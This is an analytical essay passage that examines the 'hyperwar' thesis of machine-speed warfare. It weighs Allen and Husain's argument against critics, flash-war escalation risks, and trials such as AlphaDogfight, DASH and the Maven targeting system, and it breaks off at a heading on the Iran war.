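The U.S. Naval Institute published Allen and Husain's article, *On Hyperwar*, in its magazine *Proceedings* in July 2017. Allen had commanded NATO forces in Afghanistan and served as the American envoy to the coalition against the Islamic State. Husain was the founder and chief executive of the AI company SparkCognition, and Allen sat on its board. The magazine disclosed these positions. Allen and Husain urged the United States to make strategic investments in the kind of technology that companies like SparkCognition sell, which is a reason to check their argument carefully but does not make it wrong.

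The article opens with the fictional loss of a US Navy destroyer on January 2, 2018, less than six months after publication. Hackers have entered the ship's systems undetected, blinded its sensors and locked the crew out of its defenses. A swarm of autonomous weapons then attacks in waves, and some seem to prepare the way for others. Technicians free a few defensive systems, but the crew has only seconds to react and cannot keep up. The swarm also hits the center from which sailors would fight the fires and flooding. After a few minutes, the badly wounded captain orders the crew to abandon ship.

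The article returns to the same kind of attack on May 28, 2027, this time against the fictional USS *Infinity*. An AI system detects and defeats the hackers within microseconds, and in less than a second it concludes that the intrusion is probably the start of a larger attack. Within ten seconds the ship has called the crew to battle stations and the captain is wearing an augmented-reality headset. He checks that his weapons are ready and launches the "antiswarm batteries," which send up autonomous aircraft to fight the attackers. The ship still takes three hits and loses sailors, some antennas and a Phalanx gun. Software reroutes power and helps control the damage, and the ship survives. The captain reflects that nearly every step that needed a person had put the ship at risk.

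The comparison is a flawed argument for fast decisions because, unlike the lost ship, the *Infinity* has working cyber defenses, new interceptors, better displays and automated damage control. The cyber defenses probably matter most. Even with the fastest decision software in the world, the ship of 2018 would still have sunk if hackers had kept control of its sensors and weapons. A slower crew with working sensors and the new interceptors might have saved it.

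The *Infinity*'s captain also keeps an important role, deciding once to launch the batteries, after which the machines make the many smaller decisions about which attackers to hit. American crews already did something similar when they switched a ship's defenses to automatic mode. The difference is scale, because the autonomous aircraft fight far from the ship against a swarm that can adapt. Allen and Husain do not show what would have happened if the ship had launched the aircraft without waiting for the captain. A missile flying at 1,000 meters a second covers ten kilometers in ten seconds, so the wait could matter a great deal, but only if the ship had detected the missile early enough to use those seconds.

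Allen and Husain trace the word "hyperwar" to World War II, when they say it meant a war fought in many places at once, and do not mention Warden's bombing theory. They conclude that with people almost absent from the OODA loop, responses will become nearly instantaneous. This goes too far, because a faster decision does not speed up the rest of the loop. In the earlier example of the fast missile, the computer decided in two seconds, but its interceptor then needed more than 11 seconds to reach the target.

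### Four advantages of machine decisions

Between the two stories, Allen and Husain give four reasons to expect hyperwar. The first is that people think slowly, can attend to only a few things at a time and get tired, whereas software can run in as many copies as there are computers for it. They call the result an essentially infinite supply of tactical, operational and strategic decisions. This argument is strong for large numbers of simple decisions. Such a supply would solve Adams's problem of supervising a thousand small aircraft.

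However, making more decisions does not always lead to better ones. If a thousand officers judge a strange radar signal, some will probably disagree, which may warn their commander. A thousand copies of one program will tend to make the same mistake at once, and any weakness an enemy finds in one copy will exist in all of them. Copying also adds no information, so a fleet that cannot tell where the enemy is would not find out by running more copies.

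The next reason is coordination, which Allen and Husain call concurrency of action. A small force can beat a larger one if it gathers where the enemy is weak and wins before reinforcements arrive. Machines could find that weak point, assign targets and bring weapons together faster than human staffs.

Lanchester's square law, a simple model of combat from the First World War, shows how large the effect might be. In the model, each side loses forces in proportion to the number of enemies shooting at it, so a side's fighting strength grows with the square of its size. If 100 drones fight 150 equally good ones all at once, the 100 lose, and about 112 of their enemies survive. But if the 100 arrive before the enemy can combine, and fight it in three separate groups of 50, they destroy all three groups, with about 87 drones left after the first fight, 71 after the second and 50 after the third.

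So concurrency can be decisive, but it depends on movement as well as decisions. A drone that flies at 20 meters a second needs 500 seconds to travel ten kilometers. If human planning takes another five minutes, the attack takes 800 seconds. If a computer plans it in one second, the attack takes 501 seconds. Planning is then 300 times faster, but the whole attack takes only a little over a third less time. That may still be enough to catch a separated group. If the enemy has similar software, though, its groups will start to combine just as quickly, and the larger force may still win. Allen and Husain warn that near-peer opponents are already investing heavily in these technologies, so it is hard to see why American coordination would remain superior.

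Allen and Husain also expect simpler logistics. Robots do not need food or medical evacuation, and commanders can accept losing them. The machines would need mainly energy and ammunition, so a larger share of the force could fight rather than provide support. Autonomous drones would not depend on a radio link that the enemy can jam, and would avoid the delay that makes remote piloting unsuitable for fast air combat.

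This is mostly an argument for removing people from the front line, not from the decision. The point about radio links comes closest to connecting the two, since a drone that has lost contact with its operator must either decide for itself or return. The savings also look too large. Small drones have short ranges, so somebody has to carry them forward, charge them, repair them and replace the ones that crash. Allen and Husain expect AI to help people maintain equipment, which implies that there will still be a lot to maintain.

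Their last reason is that machines can share training. An air force needs years to produce an expert pilot and loses much of that pilot's skill if he dies. If the pilot is a trained neural network, the air force can copy it onto every suitable aircraft. It can also turn an aircraft that specialized in attacking air defenses into a fighter by replacing its network with another. Allen and Husain cite reinforcement learning, in which a program improves by trial and error, and point out that self-driving cars could share what one car learns with all the others.

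They call this "transfer learning," though machine learning researchers usually use that term for applying what a system learned on one task to a different task. The copying they describe is simpler and more reliable, because an identical copy on identical hardware should perform the same task in the same way. But the skill may not work against a new enemy, because a network trained in a simulator has learned only the tactics and conditions that its trainers included or that it discovered during training. If the enemy changes tactics, every copy may be out of date at the same time, although once engineers have trained a better version, they can install it on every copy within hours.

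### From the ship to the strategic commander

Allen and Husain expect these advantages at every level of war. At the tactical level, decisions would take fractions of a second. Operational commanders would use machine learning to find enemy formations and send swarms against them across the campaign area. Strategic commanders would receive near-instant analysis of millions of gigabytes of information, giving them an unprecedented view of the war. They could then consistently act faster than the enemy could respond, at a time and place of their choosing.

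The argument weakens with each step away from the ship. An operational commander has more to interpret but can still gain a lot from faster searches of satellite images and sensor data. The American military was already working on a limited version of this in 2017. Kania reported that Project Maven aimed to have software analyzing drone video in a war zone by the end of that year. The software was meant to relieve analysts who had too much video to watch, and it did not have to choose targets by itself.

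Johnson argued that orientation is the hard part at the strategic level. More sensor data might help a little, but whether an ally will keep a promise may depend on a conversation no sensor recorded or a decision nobody has made yet. There also haven't been millions of similar wars for a program to learn from.

Time also constrains such decisions less. A warship traveling at 30 knots needs about seven days to cover 5,000 nautical miles. If a government takes one day to decide whether to send it, a machine that decided in a second would shorten the response from eight days to seven. That could occasionally matter, but far less than speed does in the ship's case. Cyberattacks and nuclear warnings are exceptions because national leaders may have only minutes to decide. A fast mistake would also do the most damage in these cases.

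Allen and Husain seem to recognize part of this difference. Their strategic commander is a person, assisted by displays, maps and intelligent software, and they predict that people will provide broad inputs while machines plan and carry out missions. By their own definition, then, hyperwar describes the fighting fairly well but is a rather poor description of how people direct the war. Their evidence supports the claim that senior commanders will have better information, but it does not show that those commanders will have to give up making decisions or that the side with more computing power will consistently win.

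### Copied skill and AI research

The argument about copied pilots is about how fast a force learns. When one drone learns a tactic on Monday and the whole force has it by Tuesday, the force benefits in the next battle, whereas a two-second decision helps in the present one. A force that learned much faster than its enemy could improve from one battle to the next even if each decision took as long as before. This argument is the closest the article comes to the research-speed thesis.

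Allen and Husain never apply this reasoning to AI research. Yet researchers also spend years learning their work, get tired and can attend to only a few problems at once. If software could do their jobs, a laboratory could copy its best researcher as easily as an air force could copy its best pilot, and could run as many copies as its computers allowed. Each useful discovery could then reach every copy immediately. Allen and Husain describe nearly all the advantages such researchers would have over people, and they call the coming change a revolution in human affairs, but in the future they describe, people still build the machines that fight.

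Copying an excellent AI fighter pilot a million times would not produce an intelligence explosion, because none of the copies could design a better network. Someone can therefore accept the article's claims about combat and reject the research-speed thesis without contradiction, by denying that machines will be able to do research or that better researchers will keep finding large improvements. But they can't argue that skills spread slowly or that experts are always scarce, because they have already accepted that software removes both limits. Allen and Husain did not take a position on the thesis, but that does not mean they doubted it.

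They returned to hyperwar in August 2018 with "AI Will Change the Balance of Power," also in *Proceedings*. A journal of Taiwan's defense ministry published a translation in 2019 as *改變戰局的人工智慧*. They argued that the outcome of conventional wars had depended mainly on which country could field more troops and keep them fighting longer, and that autonomous systems would change this by taking over soldiers' jobs. Numbers would probably still matter, as the drone example suggests, but the important number might be how many machines a country could build. They also warned in the introduction that the speed at which enemies acquired new capabilities and updated their weapons would strain old ways of buying arms.

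Scharre, who had written the preface to Kania's report, later brought the two names together in *Hyperwar*, an excerpt from his book *Four Battlegrounds*. He uses "singularity" there in nearly the same sense as Chen.

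## 2018 to 2025: the critics of combat at machine speed

Critics of hyperwar disagreed about whether it was coming. Some expected combat at machine speed and feared it, mainly because two automated forces might start or widen a war before anyone could stop them. Others doubted that machines could do enough of a commander's work for the prediction to come true. These views partly conflict, because armies that never hand decisions to machines cannot start a war between machines by accident. Much of the argument was about the same evidence: a simulated dogfight, an Army trial in the Arizona desert and the war in Ukraine.

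### The crash of May 2010

A flash war is a fast, unintended escalation between automated forces. The name comes from stock market flash crashes, the best known of which happened on May 6, 2010. That afternoon an investment company began selling 75,000 futures contracts on the S&P 500 share index, worth about $4.1 billion. According to the US regulators' report, the company had set its program to keep these sales at 9 percent of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price.

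High-frequency traders, whose programs buy and sell within fractions of a second, bought many of the contracts and soon began selling them, largely to one another. In one 14-second stretch they traded more than 27,000 contracts and ended up holding only about 200 more than before. This trading raised the volume, so the company's program sold faster and the price fell further. Then a safeguard at the futures exchange halted trading in the contract for five seconds, and its price began to recover. Share prices took a little longer to recover. At its lowest, the Dow Jones index was down almost 1,000 points on the day, about 9 percent, and exchanges later canceled more than 20,000 trades made at absurd prices, some at a cent a share.

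Paul Scharre fears that weapons could interact in the same way. Suppose two fleets sail close together during a crisis. A pilot from one fleet mistakenly turns toward a ship from the other, and the ship's software switches on the radar that guides its missiles. The first fleet's software treats that radar as a sign of attack and launches drones. The ship's software treats the launch as an attack and fires. Each rule makes sense for a force that is under attack, but together they start a battle within seconds.

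A flash war requires both fast computers and rules that make each side answer with more force than it received. If each side answers the other's last move with 20 percent more force, the force grows more than a hundredfold after 26 moves. People making one move a day would take almost four weeks to get there, which gives the two governments time to telephone each other. Machines making one move a second would take less than half a minute. But if each side answers with 20 percent less force than it received, the exchange dies down, and fast machines end it sooner. A navy controls only its own rules, and because both sides keep their software secret, nobody can test the two systems together before they meet.

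Stock exchanges can use circuit breakers because all the traders in a market depend on the exchange, which can stop them all at once and undo some of the damage afterward. Scharre told Rodriguez that war has no good way to call a timeout. No authority can halt both sides' machines, a fleet that stops alone may be destroyed, and no one can reverse the sinking of a ship.

He considers a total ban on autonomous weapons unrealistic but still wants some kind of circuit breaker. A navy could, for instance, let its machines fire ten times and then require an officer to authorize more. In a crisis that limit would probably do little harm, and it might give both governments time to talk. In open war, with missiles arriving every few seconds, the delay could sink the ship. Captains would therefore want to remove the limit once a war began, but that decision is hard when nobody knows whether one has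 begun.

### Altmann and Sauer on stability

The physicist Jürgen Altmann and the political scientist Frank Sauer had made a broader case in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Strategic Stability* (2017). Arms-control scholars call rivals stable when they have little reason to keep building weapons and neither gains by striking first in a crisis. Altmann and Sauer expected autonomous weapons to weaken both conditions. Much of the technology is commercial and software is easy to copy, so the weapons would spread quickly and each country would worry about falling behind.

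If two swarms faced each other at close range in a crisis, the side that waited to fire might lose most of its machines in seconds. Each side would therefore have a strong incentive to shoot first, and would set its swarm to react to slight signs of attack. A glint of sunlight that the software mistook for a rocket's flame could start the fighting. Altmann and Sauer concluded that governments should agree on limits before the weapons were widely in use.

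Their argument is strongest where the first shot decides the outcome. A force that has spread out its drones, or keeps a reserve out of reach, can wait to see whether the glint was a rocket. But spreading out doesn't remove another danger that Scharre described to Rodriguez. Countries can count each other's ships and aircraft before deciding whether to fight, but they can't easily compare swarming software. Two governments might each believe they would win, and they could find out for certain only by fighting.

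### Decades for armies, sooner for cyber operations

In October 2025 Scharre said armies would take decades to reach this point, and in *Four Battlegrounds* he wrote that warfare dominated by large swarms was "likely decades away, if at all".

His reasons mostly concern armed forces rather than computers. He told Rodriguez that the American military was, charitably, five years behind the leading edge in adopting AI, and perhaps ten, so the gap of 6 to 12 months between American and Chinese laboratories mattered little to him. He cited a Bloomberg estimate that AI took up about 1 percent of the US defense budget, which he called "not even a priority". Officers also tend to be careful about new ways of fighting, because they can't be sure what works until there is a war. Even the decades-old automatic modes of air defenses have seen little use in combat.

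His own historical example suggests that a large war could shorten the wait. In Napoleon's time, a soldier advancing over open ground might face two shots. By 1916, defenders with machine guns and rifles could fire 200. Armies kept sending men forward in the old way and needed three and a half years to adapt their tactics, which is still much less than "decades".

Scharre expected the fastest and most dangerous changes in cyber operations, where attacks already move at machine speed and nobody has to ship fuel or spare parts to the front. Malware has long been able to copy itself and take over computers for later attacks, but people have had to write any improvements. People designed every variant of Conficker, a worm that spread across the internet from 2008. In October 2025 Scharre was worried about malware that would adapt by itself. He thought AI models were not yet good enough at software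 engineering for that, but he was sure they would improve. His estimate of "decades" therefore applies to swarms fighting along a front, not to cyber operations.

### What a faster loop leaves out

Johnson doubted that machine learning could handle orientation, partly because war produces little data and the enemy tries to falsify what there is. Nuclear war has produced almost none. Developers would therefore have to rely on simulations. "War is not a game," he wrote, arguing that an opponent rarely keeps to the rules and will invent new ones to win.

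Johnson rejected the idea of letting machines handle tactics while people keep control of strategy, because small actions in the field can have large political effects. A machine that responds to a border shooting in two seconds may commit its government to a war. He also quoted Boyd's warning that the faster rhythm of the lower levels has to fit within the slower rhythm of the higher ones, or the whole force loses its cohesion. An army whose drones act every second under a headquarters that meets every morning could outpace its own commanders' decisions as well as the enemy's.

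*Automation and the Future of Command and Control* places the limit one step later, at the decision, which it says will still need a person's judgment and experience. It accepts that machines will greatly speed up observation, orientation and action. Much of this disagreement is probably about the word "orientation". Johnson used it to mean working out why the enemy's ships left port, not sorting radar tracks into missiles and aircraft.

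In *Prediction and Judgment* (2022), the economist Avi Goldfarb and the political scientist Jon Lindsay argued that better machines might make people more important. They treated AI as cheap prediction, meaning a cheap way to fill in missing information, such as whether a blurred shape is a tank. When one input becomes cheap, the inputs used with it become more valuable, as cheap cars raise the value of roads. A decision needs data and judgment as well as prediction, and by judgment they meant deciding which outcomes matter and how much.

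Suppose software estimates a 70 percent chance that an approaching aircraft is hostile. In open war, a captain may think that failing to stop an attacker would be ten times as bad as shooting down a harmless aircraft. He should then fire, because the chance is above his threshold of about 9 percent. In a crisis, where a wrong shot could start a war, he may reverse that ratio, which raises the threshold to about 91 percent, so he should hold his fire. A more accurate program would help him, but he would still have to judge how bad each mistake would be.

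The data can also be wrong. Scharre described VRYAN, a Soviet system of the 1980s meant to estimate the likelihood of a surprise American attack from signs such as blood bank stocks and leaders' movements. Superiors judged KGB officers by the reports they filed, so the officers filed many. Much of the system's data was therefore bogus, and a faster computer would only have produced a worthless estimate sooner. *War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus* (2023) extends the point to institutions, arguing that businesses that profit from AI usually have stable rules and shared data, which armies at war may lack.

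Goldfarb and Lindsay make a good case that judgment matters, but a person doesn't necessarily have to exercise it during the fight. The captain could set the figure of 9 or 91 percent in the morning and let the machine apply it all day. Crews do something like this when they switch on an automatic defense. In *Healthy Skepticism about the Future of Disruptive Technology and Modern War*, remarks from November 2018, Hoffman thought the need for such delegation in advance was already clear, and asked whether a person on the loop might become an "ethical artifact" that loses battles. Goldfarb and Lindsay's argument does show that settling matters in advance works badly when the right answer changes during the day. If the crisis turns into a war, or a ceasefire takes hold, somebody has to notice and change the figure.

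### Why command is not like Go

The most sweeping doubt came from *We'll Never Have a Model of an AI Major-General*, by the British international relations scholars Hunter and Bowen (2023). The paper argued that decisions in war depend on abduction, while machine learning depends on induction, and that neither more data nor more computing power can turn induction into abduction.

Induction means inferring a general rule from many cases. If nearly every radar return of a certain shape has been a missile, the next one probably is too. Abduction means inferring the best explanation for a single puzzling fact. In 1983 a Soviet warning system indicated to Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov that the United States had launched five nuclear missiles. Petrov thought a real American attack would involve far more than five, so a fault in the system explained the warning better. He did not report an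 attack, and he was right. He could not have reached that conclusion by induction, because there had been no earlier nuclear missile attacks to generalize from.

On this view, the machine victories at Go that had impressed Chinese officers are weak evidence about war, because war has no fixed rules. Two other analysts had already objected that "AlphaGo ain't warfare, and it ain't strategy". Hunter and Bowen agreed, but thought even this too generous, because the two still allowed that machines might have some tactical sense. Hunter and Bowen also cited a match from February 2023 in which the American amateur Kellin Pelrine beat a top Go program in 14 games out of 15. He used a trick that any decent club player would have spotted, though another computer program had found it. So even at Go, a program that plays better than any champion can have a gap in its understanding that an enemy could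 exploit.

Hunter and Bowen called undecidability the biggest hurdle for military AI. A problem is undecidable if no procedure can give the right answer in every case. They pointed to a proof that the card game Magic: The Gathering is complicated enough to contain such problems, so no program can always work out who will win from a given position. War is surely no simpler. But if undecidability ruled out machine command, it would rule out human command too. No human commander can calculate how a war will end, and commanders fight anyway, using rough judgments that only have to be better than the enemy's.

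The point about abduction is harder to dismiss, though it is less convincing now than when it was made. Language models now routinely suggest explanations for problems that were not in their training data, such as a fault in a program written that morning. One could call this an imitation of abduction, built from induction on a huge scale. But a commander would care mainly about whether the explanations were right, and that has to be tested whatever the process is called.

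### Which doubts better AI could remove

Hunter and Bowen's argument depends on their definition of AI as machine learning, or narrow AI. They said that general AI existed only in science fiction and that no known research program could lead to it. Johnson more carefully limited his argument to narrow AI, granting that an AGI could complete the whole OODA loop without people and might deceive and overwhelm any human opponent. His doubts about orientation therefore apply to the AI of 2022, and someone who expects AGI soon could accept them all and still expect hyperwar.

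The same goes for much of what these critics said about brittleness, such as software failing in unfamiliar situations or being fooled by an enemy's false data. Engineers may greatly reduce those faults without removing them. Hoffman guessed in 2018 that autonomy beyond narrow tasks was at least a decade or two away, or 2028 at the earliest.

Other objections apply however intelligent the machine is. Two highly intelligent systems could still escalate a crisis if each had orders to fire first when in doubt, and no outside authority could halt them both. Someone would also have to tell such a system what the war was for. Gallitelli (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence Enabled Military Decision Making Process*, made this kind of argument against COA-GPT, an experimental language-model system that drafts battle plans for a staff to choose from. He recalled Robert McNamara, the defense secretary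 who measured progress in Vietnam by counting enemy dead. The count could rise every month without bringing victory closer, and a machine told to maximize it would have pursued the same wrong goal more efficiently.

Defenders of the combat-speed thesis replied that the critics were describing what people do well, when the question was whether people could keep up. Zweibelson (2023) wrote that operators were already "falling off the loop" because of their biological limits. An article in War on the Rocks went further, arguing that advanced AI should shape American command decisions at the operational and strategic levels to preserve a competitive advantage, even when officers could not understand its best recommendations. But an officer who follows a plan he can't understand can't tell whether it is brilliant or mistaken until the results come in. Petrov also had to judge a machine's output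 before he knew the outcome, but he understood enough to doubt it.

### Chinese writers on people and machines

By 2021 there was better evidence on Chinese opinion than the handful of articles that the idea of a battlefield singularity was based on. *The PLA and Intelligent Warfare* (Pollpeter and Kerrigan, 2021), a study for the American research organization CNA, examined 52 articles that Chinese official media published between October 2017 and December 2020. About 69 percent came from the *PLA Daily*, the military's newspaper.

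Most of the writers expected people to stay in command, especially at the strategic level, and 34 of the 52 articles discussed people and machines working together. They reasoned that people would still design and manage the weapons, that war is an attempt to influence other people, and that machines lack creativity. One warned that total autonomy would be a disaster for the human race. A minority expected machines to replace humans because war would become too fast and complicated for people to handle. One writer in this minority cited AlphaGo as a reason to expect machines to take people out of the loop.

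Some of the majority's confidence may have been ideological. Maoist teaching holds that people, not weapons, decide wars, and an officer writing in a Party newspaper has good reason to repeat it. Pollpeter and Kerrigan noted that several writers cited this doctrine directly. Elsa Kania had suggested in 2017 that the PLA might pursue automation to compensate for weak officers, but Pollpeter and Kerrigan found no article proposing AI as a remedy for that problem. This is only mild evidence against her suggestion, because officers are unlikely to criticize their own corps in an official newspaper.

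Several of the writers who wanted to keep people in command also expected AI to speed up the whole OODA loop, and one expected decisions to take milliseconds or even nanoseconds. Some thought this would favor the side that struck first. Altmann and Sauer feared a similar situation, but one of the writers who favored human command described striking first as a lasting way to win.

Koichiro Takagi, a Japanese army colonel, surveyed the *PLA Daily* again after ChatGPT arrived. *Is the PLA Overestimating the Potential of Artificial Intelligence?* (Takagi 2025), published in the National Defense University's journal in Washington, examines about 370 articles on military theory from 2023, of which 132 discussed military AI and 40 discussed its use in decisionmaking. The *PLA Daily* writers knew the technology's weaknesses well. They wrote that battlefield data is unlabeled and full of deception,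 that ChatGPT can give only random answers on military matters outside its training, and that operations might move too fast for political leaders to keep up, and might escalate out of control.

Takagi also found authors who expected AI to move through three phases, from improving commanders' decisions, to drafting entire plans, to running everything from planning to combat. He concluded that the PLA understood the risks but was betting on AI anyway, because it hoped to design a new kind of war and make the United States respond to it. He compared two earlier bets. Believers in air power in the 1920s thought bombing alone could win wars, and the Second World War proved them wrong. But Germany beat France in 1940 with fewer and often worse tanks, because it had found a better way to use them.

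A few of the articles also touched on the speed of AI development. One argued that AI could come close to human intelligence but not surpass it until the technological singularity, so people would rule the battlefield for the foreseeable future. Another expected AI to control unmanned weapons in new kinds of war and then upgrade itself at high speed. The articles mention these ideas in passing and don't explain how such upgrading would work, but they show that a military writer could forecast machine speed in both combat and AI development.

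### Five dogfights in a simulator

In August 2020 DARPA held the AlphaDogfight Trials, the test that both sides cited most readily. Eight teams entered programs that flew simulated F-16s, first against test opponents and then against one another. The winning program, built by a small company called Heron Systems, then won all five fights against an experienced Air Force F-16 pilot wearing a virtual-reality headset.

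Five straight wins would happen only about 3 percent of the time between equals, so luck is a poor explanation. The program was better at that particular contest, but the conditions favored it. The aircraft fought at close range with guns only, and the program received the opponent's exact position, which a real pilot has to work out by looking. The program, which had no life to risk, often won by flying almost head-on at the human and firing just before they passed, a maneuver that training rules forbid because of the risk of collision.

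Goldfarb and Lindsay also objected that the software had adapted so closely to complicated opponents that a simpler one fooled it, a point Hunter and Bowen thought useful. A human ace would probably not have trouble with a beginner for that reason. The trials did support a narrow version of the combat-speed thesis, since aiming a gun at a crossing aircraft involves little interpretation and rewards exact timing.

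Real flights soon weakened the objection that this was only a simulation. Between December 2022 and September 2023, AI programs flew a modified F-16, the X-62A, on 21 test flights, and by the end they were dogfighting against a crewed F-16. Safety pilots sat in the cockpit but did not have to take over during the dogfights. DARPA did not say who won. The programs improved quickly, but people made the improvements, changing more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software over those months.

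### From twenty minutes to twenty seconds

In the same summer of 2020, the US Army ran Project Convergence, a series of trials at Yuma in Arizona. Satellites and aircraft collected images, software picked out likely targets, and another program, called FIRESTORM, recommended a weapon for each. Army leaders said this cut the time between spotting a target and ordering a shot from 20 minutes to 20 seconds.

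That is a large gain against moving targets. A truck driving at 30 kilometers an hour covers ten kilometers in 20 minutes but only about 170 meters in 20 seconds. However, if the shell then takes another minute to arrive, the whole process is about 16 times faster rather than 60.

The figure is weaker evidence for taking people out of the loop. Much of the original 20-minute delay came from passing information between headquarters and computers that were not connected, so linking them saved most of the time. People still approved the shots. If an officer takes ten of the remaining 20 seconds to check the target, removing him saves only ten seconds, after the Army has already saved more than 19 minutes. Those ten seconds would matter against a missile but hardly at all against a parked truck. The Army also ran the trial on its own range, under conditions it set, and had good reason to advertise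 a success.

### Ukraine

The war in Ukraine was a harder test, because both sides had every reason to use whatever worked. In October 2025, more than three and a half years after Russia's full-scale invasion, Scharre told Rodriguez that tens of thousands of drones were on the front lines and that people still controlled most of them remotely. The drones were also not cooperating in any real sense, so despite their numbers they were not the swarm that Adams or Allen and Husain had predicted.

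The main pressure toward autonomy there was jamming, not speed. Both sides jammed the radio links between pilots and drones. One response was software that could keep a drone on its chosen target over the last stretch after the link failed. Another was to connect the drone to its pilot by a long fiber-optic cable, which no one can jam. Armies paid for kilometers of cable to keep a person in control, so human reactions were evidently fast enough against soldiers and vehicles.

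Faster strikes did not make the war faster either. Both sides watched the front so closely with drones that neither could gather troops for an assault without the other noticing and preparing for it, and Scharre thought this was one reason the lines barely moved. Boyd had expected the side with the faster tempo to confuse its enemy. In Ukraine both sides could see and strike quickly, so both spread out and hid, and an attack that might once have taken a day could take weeks.

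Ukraine's greatest success with unmanned weapons also had little to do with machine decisions. Ukraine sank or damaged several Russian warships worth hundreds of millions of dollars with small explosive boats that cost a few tens of millions in total, and largely neutralized Russia's Black Sea fleet. It could accept losing many of the boats because they were cheap and had no crew.

American officers took mixed lessons from all this. Modern War Institute's *Tolstoy's Complaint* describes an Army that expects to keep leaving decisions to junior commanders while AI informs every decision. It warns that if those commanders all rely on the same imperfect model, the model will in effect centralize command. For the combat-speed thesis, the war is evidence against the idea that armies will give up human control as soon as they are under enough pressure. It provides much less evidence about swarms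 that can cooperate, because neither side had many of them.

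## 2025 and 2026: how fast AI made targeting in trials and in the Iran war

The headquarters of an air campaign has to handle hundreds of targets a day, while drone pilots in Ukraine mostly handled one at a time. In 2025 and 2026 the US military tried out software meant to speed up the headquarters' work, first in experiments in Las Vegas and then in the war against Iran. The software saved a lot of planning time, but that doesn't by itself show whether combat then moved too fast for people to make the decisions.

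### The DASH experiments

The US Air Force ran three experiments in 2025 under the name DASH (Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming). In each, software developers worked with battle managers, the crews who direct aircraft and weapons during a fight, and had a week or two to build a tool for one part of the battle managers' job.

In the first trial, battle managers worked through a simulated fight with their usual equipment, then a similar one with the new software. They had to decide which actions toward an object, such as attacking, rescuing or resupplying it, were possible, permissible and desirable. With the software, the average decision took a seventh of the time, according to an official account, *Air Force DASH sprint pioneers human-machine teaming for faster battle management decisions* (Henley, 2025). The software also produced three times as many valid answers as people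 did alone, and made errors about as often. Because the crews always worked without the software first, practice may explain some of the gain, but it is unlikely to explain a sevenfold one.

In the second experiment, in the summer of 2025, software recommended a weapon for a target that the crew had already identified. The U.S. Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* reports that the software made a recommendation in less than ten seconds and was about as accurate as people. It also reports that two companies' tools each produced more than 6,000 solutions to roughly 20 problems in an hour.

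Major General Robert Claude, who worked on the program, was less enthusiastic. Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025) quotes him as saying that people took about 16 minutes to produce three plans and the software took about eight seconds to produce ten, but that some of the software's plans would not have worked. In The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*, he gave the example of a plan to use a weapon with an infrared sensor on a cloudy day, when the sensor might not detect the target.

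Eight seconds is 1/120 of 16 minutes, and the difference in plans per second is 400-fold. But an officer still has to read the plans. If he spends one minute on each of the ten, the decision is ready after about ten minutes instead of 16, and a mistake like the infrared one could easily take longer than a minute to notice. Six thousand solutions to 20 problems is 300 per problem. No officer would read them all, so another program would have to choose which ones to show him, which is the situation Adams worried about in 2001.

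In the third experiment, in September 2025, the software planned better than the human crews as well as faster. American, Canadian and British crews worked on more complicated problems, such as moving aircraft whose base had come under attack or protecting a disabled ship. Henley reports in *Human-machine teaming in battle management* that the crews needed about 19 minutes and that only 48 percent of their plans were viable and tactically valid. The software took less than a minute, and 97 percent of the best tool's plans were valid.

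That comparison puts the best of several tools against a typical human result. Colonel John Ohlund, who ran the program, gave further reasons for caution in Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in 'battle management' experiment* (2026). The organizers deliberately chose problems outside the crews' normal training, and one participant had two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. Everyone received about 20 pages of background, but the people forgot some of it under pressure, while the best tools retained it. The company behind the winning tool had also reworked every spreadsheet and translated the written guidance into a form its software could use. The one-minute figure excludes that work, which somebody would have to repeat in a war whenever the data changed.

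Most of the test left out weather because the simulation could not fully include it. The organizers added it by hand as closed airfields and delays, so a tool could score 97 percent and still recommend an infrared weapon on a cloudy day.

Ohlund said that none of the tools was ready for operational use and that drafting options is one of 13 steps toward a plan a force can carry out. If all 13 steps took equally long, making one 20 times faster would shorten the whole process by about 7 percent. The Air Force hopes to automate the other steps too. A later official account, Henley's *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration*, gives no times or error rates. For the experiment it describes, Ohlund wanted ambiguous problems without a perfect answer. These test orientation better than the earlier problems did, but they are much harder to score.

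### How Maven turns sensor data into a strike

The Maven Smart System, made mainly by the American company Palantir, is the software the US military already uses for this work. It grew out of Project Maven, the drone-video program of 2017. The fullest public description is CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*

Maven first gathers information onto one map. In 2024 the version at Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, drew on 179 data sources. These can include satellite images, drone video, radar, intercepted signals and documents. Computer-vision programs search the images and put a yellow box around anything that looks like a target. An analyst is supposed to check what the programs have marked.

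Once a user selects a target, Maven lists the aircraft and other weapons that could strike it and compares them by distance, fuel and time to strike. The user picks one, orders the strike from the same screen and watches the result through a drone or satellite. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) reports that Maven can then go through the damage reports and draw up a new target list within minutes. This may be one of Maven's more valuable functions, given Luttwak's complaint about damage reports in 1991.

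Maven saves time mainly by reducing the work of moving information around. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief AI officer, said in March 2026 that the same work had once required eight or nine systems, with people moving data between them. Drew Cukor, the retired Marine colonel who first directed Project Maven, said that his people spent 97 percent of their time collecting data and 3 percent analyzing it. At that ratio, an hour's work includes about 58 minutes of collecting and two of analysis, so software could save up to 58 minutes without shortening the analysis. A headquarters could then use that time to examine the same target more carefully or to prepare another 29 targets at two minutes each.

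In a series of exercises in 2023 and 2024, about 20 people in the Army's 18th Airborne Corps using Maven matched the performance of a targeting cell from the 2003 Iraq war that had more than 2,000 staff, according to an assessment that CSIS quotes. Other figures are less well supported. An unnamed official at the government's mapping and imagery agency said that computer vision made targeting ten times faster and that language models made it another five times faster. Palantir claims that the number of Maven users has doubled every six months for more than two years. CSIS applied that rate to a reported 20,000 users in May 2025 to get an estimate of roughly 80,000.

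The language model in Maven was Anthropic's Claude, which let users ask questions in ordinary English and looked for patterns in thousands of detections. In 2026 Anthropic refused to drop contract terms that restricted Claude's use in mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous lethal weapons. The Pentagon, which wanted permission for "any lawful use", declared the company a supply-chain risk, and Anthropic challenged the decision in court. The dispute suggests that the Pentagon wanted to keep the option of removing people from some decisions, but it isn't evidence that Maven had already removed them.

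### More than 13,000 targets in 38 days

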